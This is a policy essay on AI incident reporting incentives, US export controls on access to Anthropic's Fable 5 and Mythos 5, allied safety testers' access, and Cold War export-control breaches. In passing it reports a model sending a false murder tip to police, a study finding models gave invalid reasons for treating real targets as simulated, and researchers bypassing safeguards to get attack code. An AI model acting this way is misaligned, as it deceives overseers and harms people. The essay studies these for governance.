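An honest report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would find the same information very useful. An AI company could also reasonably fear losing its foreign customers after its next report, because the June 2026 order that closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners followed a claim about a jailbreak.

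Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company £2 million in fines and lawsuits, and being caught hiding it would cost £10 million. A company that cared only about money would hide any incident with less than a 20% chance of discovery. The figures below are invented, and each row adds a change to the row before.

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding it and being found out | Hides it if the chance of discovery is below |
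|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and lawsuits only | £2 million | £10 million | 20% |
| Either outcome carries a 2% risk of an export ban costing £500 million | £12 million | £20 million | 60% |
| Partial immunity cuts a reporter's fines and lawsuits to £0.5 million | £10.5 million | £20 million | 52.5% |
| Time to make repairs cuts a reporter's risk of a ban to 0.2% | £1.5 million | £20 million | 7.5% |
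| Concealment carries an extra £20 million penalty | £1.5 million | £40 million | 3.75% |

Immunity from fines does little to encourage reporting while an export ban remains possible. A government cannot promise never to restrict a model after a report, because some reports will describe a real emergency. It could promise time to fix the problem before any restriction, unless the danger is immediate, and it should put that promise in writing before it asks for reports.

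Confidentiality is the easiest protection to offer. A law can exempt reports from public disclosure, as California's does, but the government that receives a report can still act on it. Removing the company's name also helps less than it would in most industries, because there are only a handful of leading developers and a competent reader could often identify the company from the model's tools and abilities.

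*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed legal protection for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. In November 2026 the American task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such limits would not bind private plaintiffs or foreign regulators. The Justice Department's December guidance told companies to detect and fix problems quickly and kept open the possibility of prosecution, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

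Immunity for reporting incidents could let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. Narrower immunity would avoid most of this problem. Prosecutors could not use the report itself as evidence, but they could still bring a case with evidence from elsewhere, and victims could still sue. American aviation has a limited protection of this kind. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

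**A neutral intermediary** can make these promises easier to believe. The American aviation regulator started its reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could ground them, so the next year it had NASA collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before the regulator sees anything. METR has a similar role for Anthropic. Their agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. But Anthropic chose to invite METR, and another company might not.

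AISI would make a good intermediary because it has no power to punish anyone. The American institute is less suitable because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. A company's lawyers will notice that a candid report would go to the same department that could block its foreign sales.

A mandatory duty to report incidents covers companies that would never volunteer the information, but it doesn't cover incidents that a company has failed to notice. Anthropic took seven months to discover the break-in of January 2026. In July, one of its models sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained about the delay. A reporting deadline that started at detection would have allowed nearly all of that delay, and Anthropic could not have met one that started at the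 event. A law therefore needs a separate duty to monitor for incidents and keep logs.

GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to failures during training and testing, requiring independent investigations of the most serious events, and trying out legal protection for early reports. Requiring companies to report every near miss seems excessive. They would have a strong reason to define the term narrowly, and the reports they did file might be very bland. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine examples from safety-critical industries, discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. An alliance could require reports of any unauthorised entry into a real system, even if no one was injured, and let companies report near misses to an intermediary under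 a promise of limited immunity.

That promise must still hold when AISI shares a report with another country. If AISI forwards an American company's report to a partner that then fines the company, AISI will receive no more reports. The EU is the difficult case, because the AI Office both takes part in the network and enforces the AI Act. AISI should warn the AI Office immediately of any urgent danger, and ask for the company's consent before forwarding the rest of a voluntary report.

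## Choosing the legal route and giving allied testers access to models

A British institute that wants an American test set, a transcript or early access to a model must get it through a legal route. The route affects how soon the material arrives, who else may have it and how easily someone can stop the next delivery.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Immediate | Everyone, including rivals | None |
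| Individual licence | Weeks or months for each request | One recipient, usually one item | The government can refuse the next request |
| Standing licence exception | Immediate once the rule exists | Anyone who meets its conditions | The government can amend the rule, usually in public |
| Exemption under a treaty or statute | Immediate once it exists, which may take years | Approved users in named countries | Slow, because it usually takes a formal legal step |
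| Memorandum between institutes | Months to negotiate, then days | The institutes' own material | Either side can stop at any time |
| Private agreement between a developer and a foreign institute | Days or weeks | The developer's models | The developer can stop at once, and its government can press it to |

No legal route lets a government take back a file it has sent, so reversibility here means the power to stop further sharing. Access to a running model can be revoked because the developer keeps the model. This makes access fairly safe to grant, but an ally can lose it within hours.

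The April 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes is a memorandum. It doesn't override a licence requirement, and it can't oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to give anyone access to a model, so AISI still relies on voluntary arrangements with the developers for early access.

One project may need several routes. To test an unreleased American model, AISI might download a public harness, receive the American institute's questions under the memorandum, apply for a licence for one elicitation technique, and get access to the model through an agreement with its developer. The full test cannot start until all four are in place.

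### CoCom's case-by-case approvals

CoCom's members approved sales of embargoed items one at a time. A company that wanted to sell such an item to a Communist country asked its own government for an exception, and the government put the request to the other members, whose representatives met weekly in Paris. All of them had to agree. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the results for 1974 and 1977:

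| Outcome | 1974 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,243 | 836 |
| Refused | 12 | 31 |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 44 |
| Still pending | 109 | 176 |
| Total | 1,380 | 1,087 |

CoCom members refused fewer than 1% of requests in 1974 and about 3% in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed in 1977. These percentages make CoCom look more lenient than it was. In 1976 companies withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that members approved. Some of those companies presumably expected a refusal.

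Delay was a bigger problem than refusal. Members had 18 days to decide. If they missed that deadline, the request automatically went back on the agenda two weeks later, and the country that had made it could then allow further extensions a week at a time. The United States missed the deadline most often. In Washington, officials from five departments considered each request, with the CIA advising, and if they disagreed, it could go up through two more committees. GAO examined 76 requests that reached the United States in 1977 and found that some American officials handling them did not know there was a deadline.

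American exporters suffered too. They made about half of all requests, largely because they led the world in computers, and needing CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most of their cases.

A member could go ahead despite a refusal by declaring a "national interest exception", but members did this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government with a difficult case kept it away from CoCom and spoke to the other governments directly, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

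A similar process would be too slow for testing a model before its release. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government invites developers to show it new models up to 30 days before release. If a developer offered AISI the same 30 days and AISI applied for a licence on the first day, a decision after 18 days would leave 12 for testing. A single two-week postponement would delay the decision to day 32, after the model's release.

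Governments could avoid most of this by licensing the tester instead of the model. A two-year licence could cover named staff at AISI for any model that a particular developer chose to show them. Officers would then examine AISI's security once instead of before every launch. Licences for single items make more sense for material that stays useful for months, such as a strong elicitation technique.

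### The AUKUS exemption

AUKUS is the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. It is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers joint work on advanced technology, including AI. American arms-export rules hindered this work because engineers often needed a licence to exchange drawings or even advice. In December 2023 Congress provided for an exemption, on condition that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to America's. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after the partnership began.

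Companies may now exchange many military items and much technical data without a licence, as long as the transfer stays within the three countries. American companies must be registered with the State Department, and Australian and British ones must be "authorised users", a status that involves vetting. The sender must keep records.

The item must also not appear on the Excluded Technology List, which includes much missile technology and certain source code and manufacturing know-how. Companies still need licences for listed items, but the State Department aims to decide within 30 days if the transfer supports an agreement between governments, and within 45 days otherwise.

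The Australian government predicted that the exemption would cover more than 70% of US defence exports to Australia that fell under the arms rules. It also expected matching changes in Australian law to remove about 900 permits, for exports worth A$5 billion a year. But it made these forecasts before anyone had used the exemption, and a company that qualifies may still prefer a licence it already understands.

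In an earlier attempt, the United States signed defence-trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007 that also promised licence-free transfers between approved companies. The treaties took effect in 2012 and 2013, but few companies used them, partly because they excluded many items and joining was burdensome. Critics of the AUKUS exemption complained that it too excluded some of the advanced technology the partners meant to develop together.

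An AI exemption would fail in the same way if its exclusions covered most of what testers want to exchange. Before agreeing on the exclusions, the institutes could count how many of their last 50 exchanges the exemption would have allowed. If it would have allowed only 15, they would need to shorten the list of exclusions.

An exemption can also require the recipient country to tighten its own law. To meet Congress's condition, Australia made it an offence to pass controlled technology to many foreign nationals inside Australia without a permit, much like the American rule on deemed exports. If an exemption for AI testers came with the same condition, a small institute with a multinational staff might lose more than it gained.

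AUKUS would be a poor basis for the institutes' network because only three of the network's ten members belong to it. The AUKUS exemption also did not protect Britain in June 2026, because it applies to military items and the US government restricted Anthropic's models under its separate rules for dual-use goods.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release beforehand.

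Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the company now needed an individual licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

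The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers could check it because several of those models were publicly available.

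AISI's testers could not check Fable itself, because the order made no exception for allied testers and Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it was unusually well placed to judge whether the new bypass mattered.

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. This was a single anonymous source, but no ally got an exemption. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

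On 17 June French President Emmanuel Macron led talks at the G7 summit about giving allies access through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). Washington adopted a version of this idea nine days later, but for its own companies and agencies. In a second letter, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Chatham House noted that all the approved organisations were American.

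A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, while a British government tester could not. The second letter also kept the restriction on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards, became available again first. That order makes sense if the government trusted particular recipients more than it trusted the safeguards. But in that case it had no good reason to exclude an institute that had already tested the safeguards at Anthropic's invitation.

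The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July but was still arranging wider access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

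AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the test behind the incident that AISI reported in August. They found that both Mythos 5 and models from other developers gave invalid reasons for treating real targets as simulated. American developers needed to know this, and they learned it because a foreign institute had access to the models.

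That July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional committee that nobody outside the Commerce Department had formally reviewed the June order (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a private letter that creates a new licence requirement. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal chance to point out that the order would cut allies off.

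### The request of September and its reversal

British testers lost early access again in September, this time without an export order. Anthropic launched its next model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Around the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

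On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

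This is a reasonable concern. A model that can find unknown flaws in software will find them in American hospitals and power stations, and the government would like to repair those flaws before more people have the model. Each additional tester also adds a place where an intruder might gain access or the model might escape from a badly isolated test.

But that doesn't mean the tests must happen one after the other. AISI and the US government both tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A senior official told Politico that American review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the Fable tests unless the Americans started earlier. If the US government has a model for 30 days before release and uses 25 of them, an ally that has to wait gets only five, and so loses most of its testing time even though no one refused it access.

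The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" of this, but that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

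The interruption lasted at least 32 days, because news that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 was out by 9 September. A whole model launch fell within that time. Counting only from the first report of the request to the first report of its reversal gives 17 days.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in London sends a prompt to a model in the United States, the model's weights stay on the American server and only an answer comes back. The June order treated such access as an export. The government lifted the order before any court had settled whether the law allows access to be treated that way.

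Lutnick cited a provision of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, along with a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used the power over emerging technologies. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case of the department applying it to every foreign person worldwide.

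The main argument against the government is that the deemed-export rule requires a release of technology, and access to a model does not release the technology inside it. In 2016 BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the design.

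BIS had also given companies opinions on a similar question in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Each time it concluded that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. That January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power. The bill is some evidence of this, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

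The government's best reply is that a model can be distilled, meaning that somebody asks it a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Someone with enough access may therefore acquire part of the technology without seeing the weights. However, a skilled engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. It would be odd to treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release in only one of these cases.

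Rozenshtein's narrower theory, that a model's dangerous answers may be controlled technology, avoids this problem because the user certainly receives the answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention any type of answer.

There is also a policy argument for controlling access. If the law controls only possession of the weights, a foreign army could legally use the most capable model through a website. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that officials increasingly care about who can use a capability, whereas export law deals with things that cross borders. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but I think the companies have the stronger reading of the current rules, at least for customers and testers who never handle the weights. The government's case is stronger for Anthropic's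 foreign employees who do handle them.

Allied testers such as AISI would need an exemption under either legal theory. If the government controlled all access, AISI would need permission to use a model at all. A control on only dangerous answers would not affect most customers, but testers ask for such answers hundreds of times. AISI could then use the model without permission for everything except its most important tests.

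Legion, a legal start-up, sued over the June order because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. A win for Legion would not have helped AISI in September, because the White House had only made a request and the law does not require a company to show its model to foreign testers. But Kessler had told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the official path. A company that had already lost two models for 19 days would have found it hard to treat the next request as optional.

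### Making access harder to withdraw

The June order and the September request interrupted allied testing in different ways, and American officials didn't cite AISI's conduct as the reason for either. The June order was meant to keep a capability from hostile armies, but it defined forbidden recipients by nationality and so stopped safety testing as a side effect. One sentence exempting named testers would have avoided this. The Commerce Department wrote a list of trusted recipients within two weeks, so it could presumably have written that exemption too.

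A serious argument for informal access is that Britain regained it quickly. Ministers lobbied, and the September request was gone within weeks of becoming public, whereas the AUKUS exemption took almost three years. Developers may also show a friendly institute more when they know they can stop, and a binding treaty might lead their lawyers to limit access to what the text required.

But Britain has more influence than most of the network's members. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models, and Narayan could raise the matter at a summit hosted by the king. Kenya would find it harder to get Washington to reverse a decision. Even if access is restored quickly, a model that launches in the meantime misses its pre-release test. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such episodes and called any British strategy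 that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The access did return. In December 2026 AISI published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Nobody outside the process can tell whether American policy now protects such tests or only allows them. The administration reportedly completed its framework for testing new models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Information reported in November that the government was still refusing to release details. Allied institutes therefore cannot look up whether they have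 to wait for American testers to finish, or for how long.

University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. No American government is likely to promise access in every emergency, but it might agree to some modest rules of procedure:

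1. Allied testers on an agreed list may start work on a new model when American testers do.
2. An order that restricts foreign access does not apply to those testers, whatever their nationality, unless it names them and gives a reason.
3. If the government does suspend them, the suspension ends after 14 days unless a senior official renews it in writing.
4. The testers report any flaw they find in American systems to the American government first, and do not publish it until the owner has had time to repair it.
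5. They run dangerous tests only in an environment that an American specialist has inspected.

Under these rules, Anthropic would still have had to withdraw Fable from its customers on 12 June, but it could have kept the model running for AISI. AISI could have tried the reported bypass over the weekend and told British hospitals and banks by Monday whether the bypass put them at risk. It could also have given Washington a second opinion from testers who did not work for Anthropic, Amazon or the US government. In September, the rules would have let AISI test Mythos 5.1 during the same weeks as the Americans.

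Britain would offer the last two rules in return. They address the White House's stated worry about the security of American systems more directly than making AISI wait would. The inspection is also a fair request after AISI's own incident in July.

The United States has its own reasons to agree. Since July 2025 it has run a programme to sell American AI systems to allies, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* quotes an industry source who expected foreign customers to hesitate after the June order. The Surrey researchers compare AI with satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Britain cannot afford to build a rival to the leading American models, and the researchers advise against trying. They suggest running advanced models locally, where no foreign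 government can switch them off. But open-weight models only partly meet customers' needs, and testers cannot use them as a substitute because testing requires the particular model that is about to be released.

The administration could set out these rules in a memorandum within months, but it could drop them just as fast. A published licence exception would be firmer, since the government would have to amend it openly, but it would not stop the White House from quietly asking a company to wait. Only a statute could deal with both problems, by exempting the listed testers from any control on remote access and requiring the government to put in writing any request to delay them. Congress could attach such a clause to the Remote Access Security Act, since that bill would give the Commerce Department clear authority for orders like the one in June.

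## Detecting and answering breaches by members

Washington is more likely to guarantee allied access to its models if it can detect when an ally breaks the rules and if the allies have agreed how to respond. CoCom had no power to punish a member, and its best-known breach was discovered only after the Soviet Union had installed the machines sold to it.

### Four kinds of breach

Officials need to know who broke the rule and whether they hid it. A government may need help investigating an exporter that lied to it, but if the government itself approved the export, its allies have to change its mind.

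| Kind of breach | Under CoCom | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A firm deceives its government | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg described advanced machine tools as simple ones | A private evaluator obtains a hacking tool for testing and sells it |
| A government interprets a rule loosely | French presses went to the Soviet Union without CoCom's approval | A ministry decides that an elicitation technique falls just below the threshold |
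| A government openly claims an exception | Members declared a "national interest exception" about 12 times in 30 years | A government tells its partners that it will give a restricted test to an outside country |
| The item leaks through a third country | Controlled goods reached the Soviet bloc through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland | A foreign contractor copies files from an institute's server |

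*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how an American export request exposed unapproved French sales to the Soviet Union. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell the Soviets ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind because the Soviets could buy similar ones from France. When it took the case to CoCom, investigators found that French exporters had already sold such machines without CoCom's approval. France never admitted this, so CoCom refused the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

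It is hard to prove that a government has interpreted a rule too loosely, because the government can say in good faith that the item was never on the list. The 1987 National Academies panel found that American firms unsure whether an item was controlled tended to ask for approval or turn down the order, while foreign firms were more likely to ship it. The published record doesn't show whether the French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland was a loose interpretation of the rules or a deliberate evasion.

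Openly claiming an exception to the sharing rules does less damage than secretly breaking them, because the other members at least know what was shared and with whom. An AI alliance should make exceptions easy to claim, perhaps with 14 days' notice, so that governments have less reason to hide awkward cases.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

Around 1980 a spy ring led by John Walker, an American navy man, told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. A small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian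 state, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the first order was for four nine-axis milling machines at $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. CoCom's rules prohibited sales of machine tools that could control movement along three or more axes at once. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to help an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told its own government that the computers were for that simpler machine. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, disguised as drilling machines.

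MITI's inspectors approved the first application without questioning it, although the model named on it did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. They had little time for such checks. Wrubel reports that in 1987 Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules and Norway had six export-licensing officials, while the American licensing office had 488. Japanese newspapers also reported suspicions that MITI staff had advised Toshiba on getting around the rules. If they did, the firm did not simply deceive the government.

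Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. According to Japanese officials, Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sale unless somebody paid him, and then wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had worked out that the sale took place from a series of clues. Both accounts may be true.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the case, reports that the United States presented its intelligence to Japan in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. A senior Pentagon official tried again that December with better intelligence, but Japan rejected it using information that Toshiba had supplied. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987. Japan started one only in April, after reports in the American press, and then admitted the breach.

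Tokyo had cleared Toshiba on the company's own evidence. An investigation that Toshiba later commissioned described how whistle-blowers were stifled and records burned, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. An AI alliance should therefore give insiders a way to report a breach to someone outside their own employer and government. When one member accuses another, an investigator from a third member should collect the evidence.

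A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The fine was about 0.05% of the value of the two contracts. The Japanese government barred the company from exporting to Communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. The chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

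Even the export ban might not have deterred a company that expected to escape detection. The contracts were worth $28 million, so a firm that considered only sales would have gone ahead if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 28%.

### Whether the machines made Soviet submarines quieter

The Pentagon blamed the sales for a sudden improvement in Soviet submarines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* reported an American intelligence estimate that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of Toshiba products for up to five years.

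Much of the case against this claim concerns dates. The Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki pointed out that Soviet submarines began getting quieter around 1980, before the machines arrived. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the newest submarines, the Sierra and Akula classes, because the Soviets had launched them by mid-1984. Kumagai, who accompanied the Toshiba technicians as an interpreter, said the machines were not fully tested until that autumn. He also said two of them went to a shipyard that built only surface vessels, though he believed the other two went to one that built submarines.

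The Soviets had also made their submarines quieter by mounting the engines so that they vibrated less and by reducing the noise of water flowing through the cooling pumps. They may already have had suitable milling machines, since Toshiba's investigators said the company's workers had seen French ones when they installed their own in 1983. An American government source replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in" (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). But that source was anonymous, and the remark doesn't fit the dates well.

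The machines probably did little for submarines already in the water. They may have done more for later submarines, since Polmar expected the machines to help the Soviets make good propellers faster and more cheaply, and perhaps make quieter propellers.

This uncertainty largely explains why estimates of the damage range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Suppose that restoring the American lead would cost $30 billion. If the machines caused all of the Soviet improvement, the sale did $30 billion of damage, but if they caused a tenth of it, the sale did about $3 billion. The estimates also cover different things. One estimate of $8 billion was for new ways of tracking submarines, while a Pentagon estimate of $25–30 billion was for anti-submarine work over 15 to 20 years, or roughly $1.3–2 billion a year.

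Some of the people quoting large figures also wanted more funding. The CIA officer writes that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines. After an AI leak, a security agency might similarly exaggerate the harm, and the institute that lost the material would probably play it down. Both should have to state what the recipient could already do without the leaked item.

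### American controls on allies' exports

The scandal led other governments to investigate their own exporters. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) reports that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with machine-tool companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets. The investigations found further offences, and few NATO members appeared to be enforcing their rules adequately.

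The United States had long tried to make up for this by controlling the resale of American goods abroad, which no other CoCom member did. The National Academies panel thought these controls achieved little. If an ally's government did not stop a doubtful sale, officials in Washington were unlikely to stop it from a distance. Foreign companies often ignored the requirement, especially when their products contained only a few American parts. The controls also did not apply to the equally advanced goods that the allies made themselves.

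Businessmen and officials in every country the panel visited strongly resented the controls, even though the burden on their companies was still fairly light. They saw the controls as a sign of mistrust and an intrusion on their sovereignty, and Britain passed a law to block such foreign claims. In 1986 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission might ask a court whether CoCom's rules were compatible with the European treaties.

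### Undercutting under Wassenaar

CoCom's members were supposed to consult one another before selling an embargoed item. Under the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), members only have to notify one another of certain sales and refusals, and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. The notifications cover only customers in non-member countries, so they leave out sales to Russia, which is a member.

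No rule therefore stops a member from undercutting another by selling what the other has refused to sell. American companies had already lost sales this way when Washington imposed controls alone. In July 1978 President Carter denied Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* records that the contract eventually went to a French firm.

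Notifying other members of a refusal can warn careful governments that an ally has doubts about a customer, but it can also alert less careful ones that the customer still needs a supplier.

Suppose Japan's institute refuses to give a university group a program that writes jailbreaks, because the group shares its computers with a company under sanctions. The group then asks Canada's institute, which does not know about the computers. A rule like Wassenaar's would let Canada approve the request even if it knew of the refusal. A better rule would require Canada to check a shared list of refusals from the past 12 months and speak to Japan before approving the same item for the same recipient. Canada would still make the decision and would have to record its reasons, but Japan could not block it, as any member could under CoCom's unanimity rule.

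### Free exchange inside a common wall

The National Academies panel proposed replacing much of this with what it called a community of common controls. Members would apply the same strict controls to exports to the Soviet bloc and trade far more freely among themselves. The United States could then drop its re-export controls on allies, because every member would check items leaving the community equally strictly.

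The panel saw that a country might profit by staying outside and selling to everyone. It thought the members could prevent this only by strictly controlling their own exports to that country, and that they would also have to bring in newly industrialising countries, whose controls varied. A CoCom subcommittee had sorted about 20 non-members into groups. It put South Korea among those that shared CoCom's aims but lacked adequate controls, and Singapore among those that did not share its aims and had few or no controls. Both countries now belong to the network of AI institutes, so any such grouping needs regular review.

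At Versailles in January 1988, CoCom members agreed to stiffen penalties, hire more inspectors and share intelligence on suspicious traders. In return, the United States would require fewer licences for exports to them. Lachica and Browning reported that the changes could eventually remove 36,000 such licences a year, out of a total of 104,000. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, worried that the United States would give up its leadership if it relied more on the allies.

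Shared controls are only as strong as the least careful member's. This matters more for files than for machine tools, because every partner that holds a copy adds to the chance of a leak.

Even within a shared security perimeter, the AI institutes should therefore limit how the strongest elicitation techniques are passed on. An institute that received such a technique would ask the sender before sharing it further, and the sender would have five working days to answer. This would be a form of re-export control, but much narrower than the American one. It would also protect British techniques shared with the United States, which should make it easier for allies to accept.

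### Finding a leak when nothing is missing

Toshiba Machine's sale stayed secret for years, even though its customers had to move and install machines that weighed more than 220 tonnes each. Copying a folder of prompts is harder to detect, because anyone can do it in seconds, the original stays where it was, and nothing passes through customs.

**Access logs** record who opened a file, when, and how much they copied. They are most useful when the owner keeps the file on its own server and lets allied staff read it there, because a partner hosting the file could alter the logs to hide a leak. But a log can't show whether a reader photographed the screen or remembered the method.

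A log also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. They had reportedly used it continuously since its release and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. An alliance that allowed five named readers at each of nine partner institutes would have only 45 people to check, plus any contractors who could access the servers.

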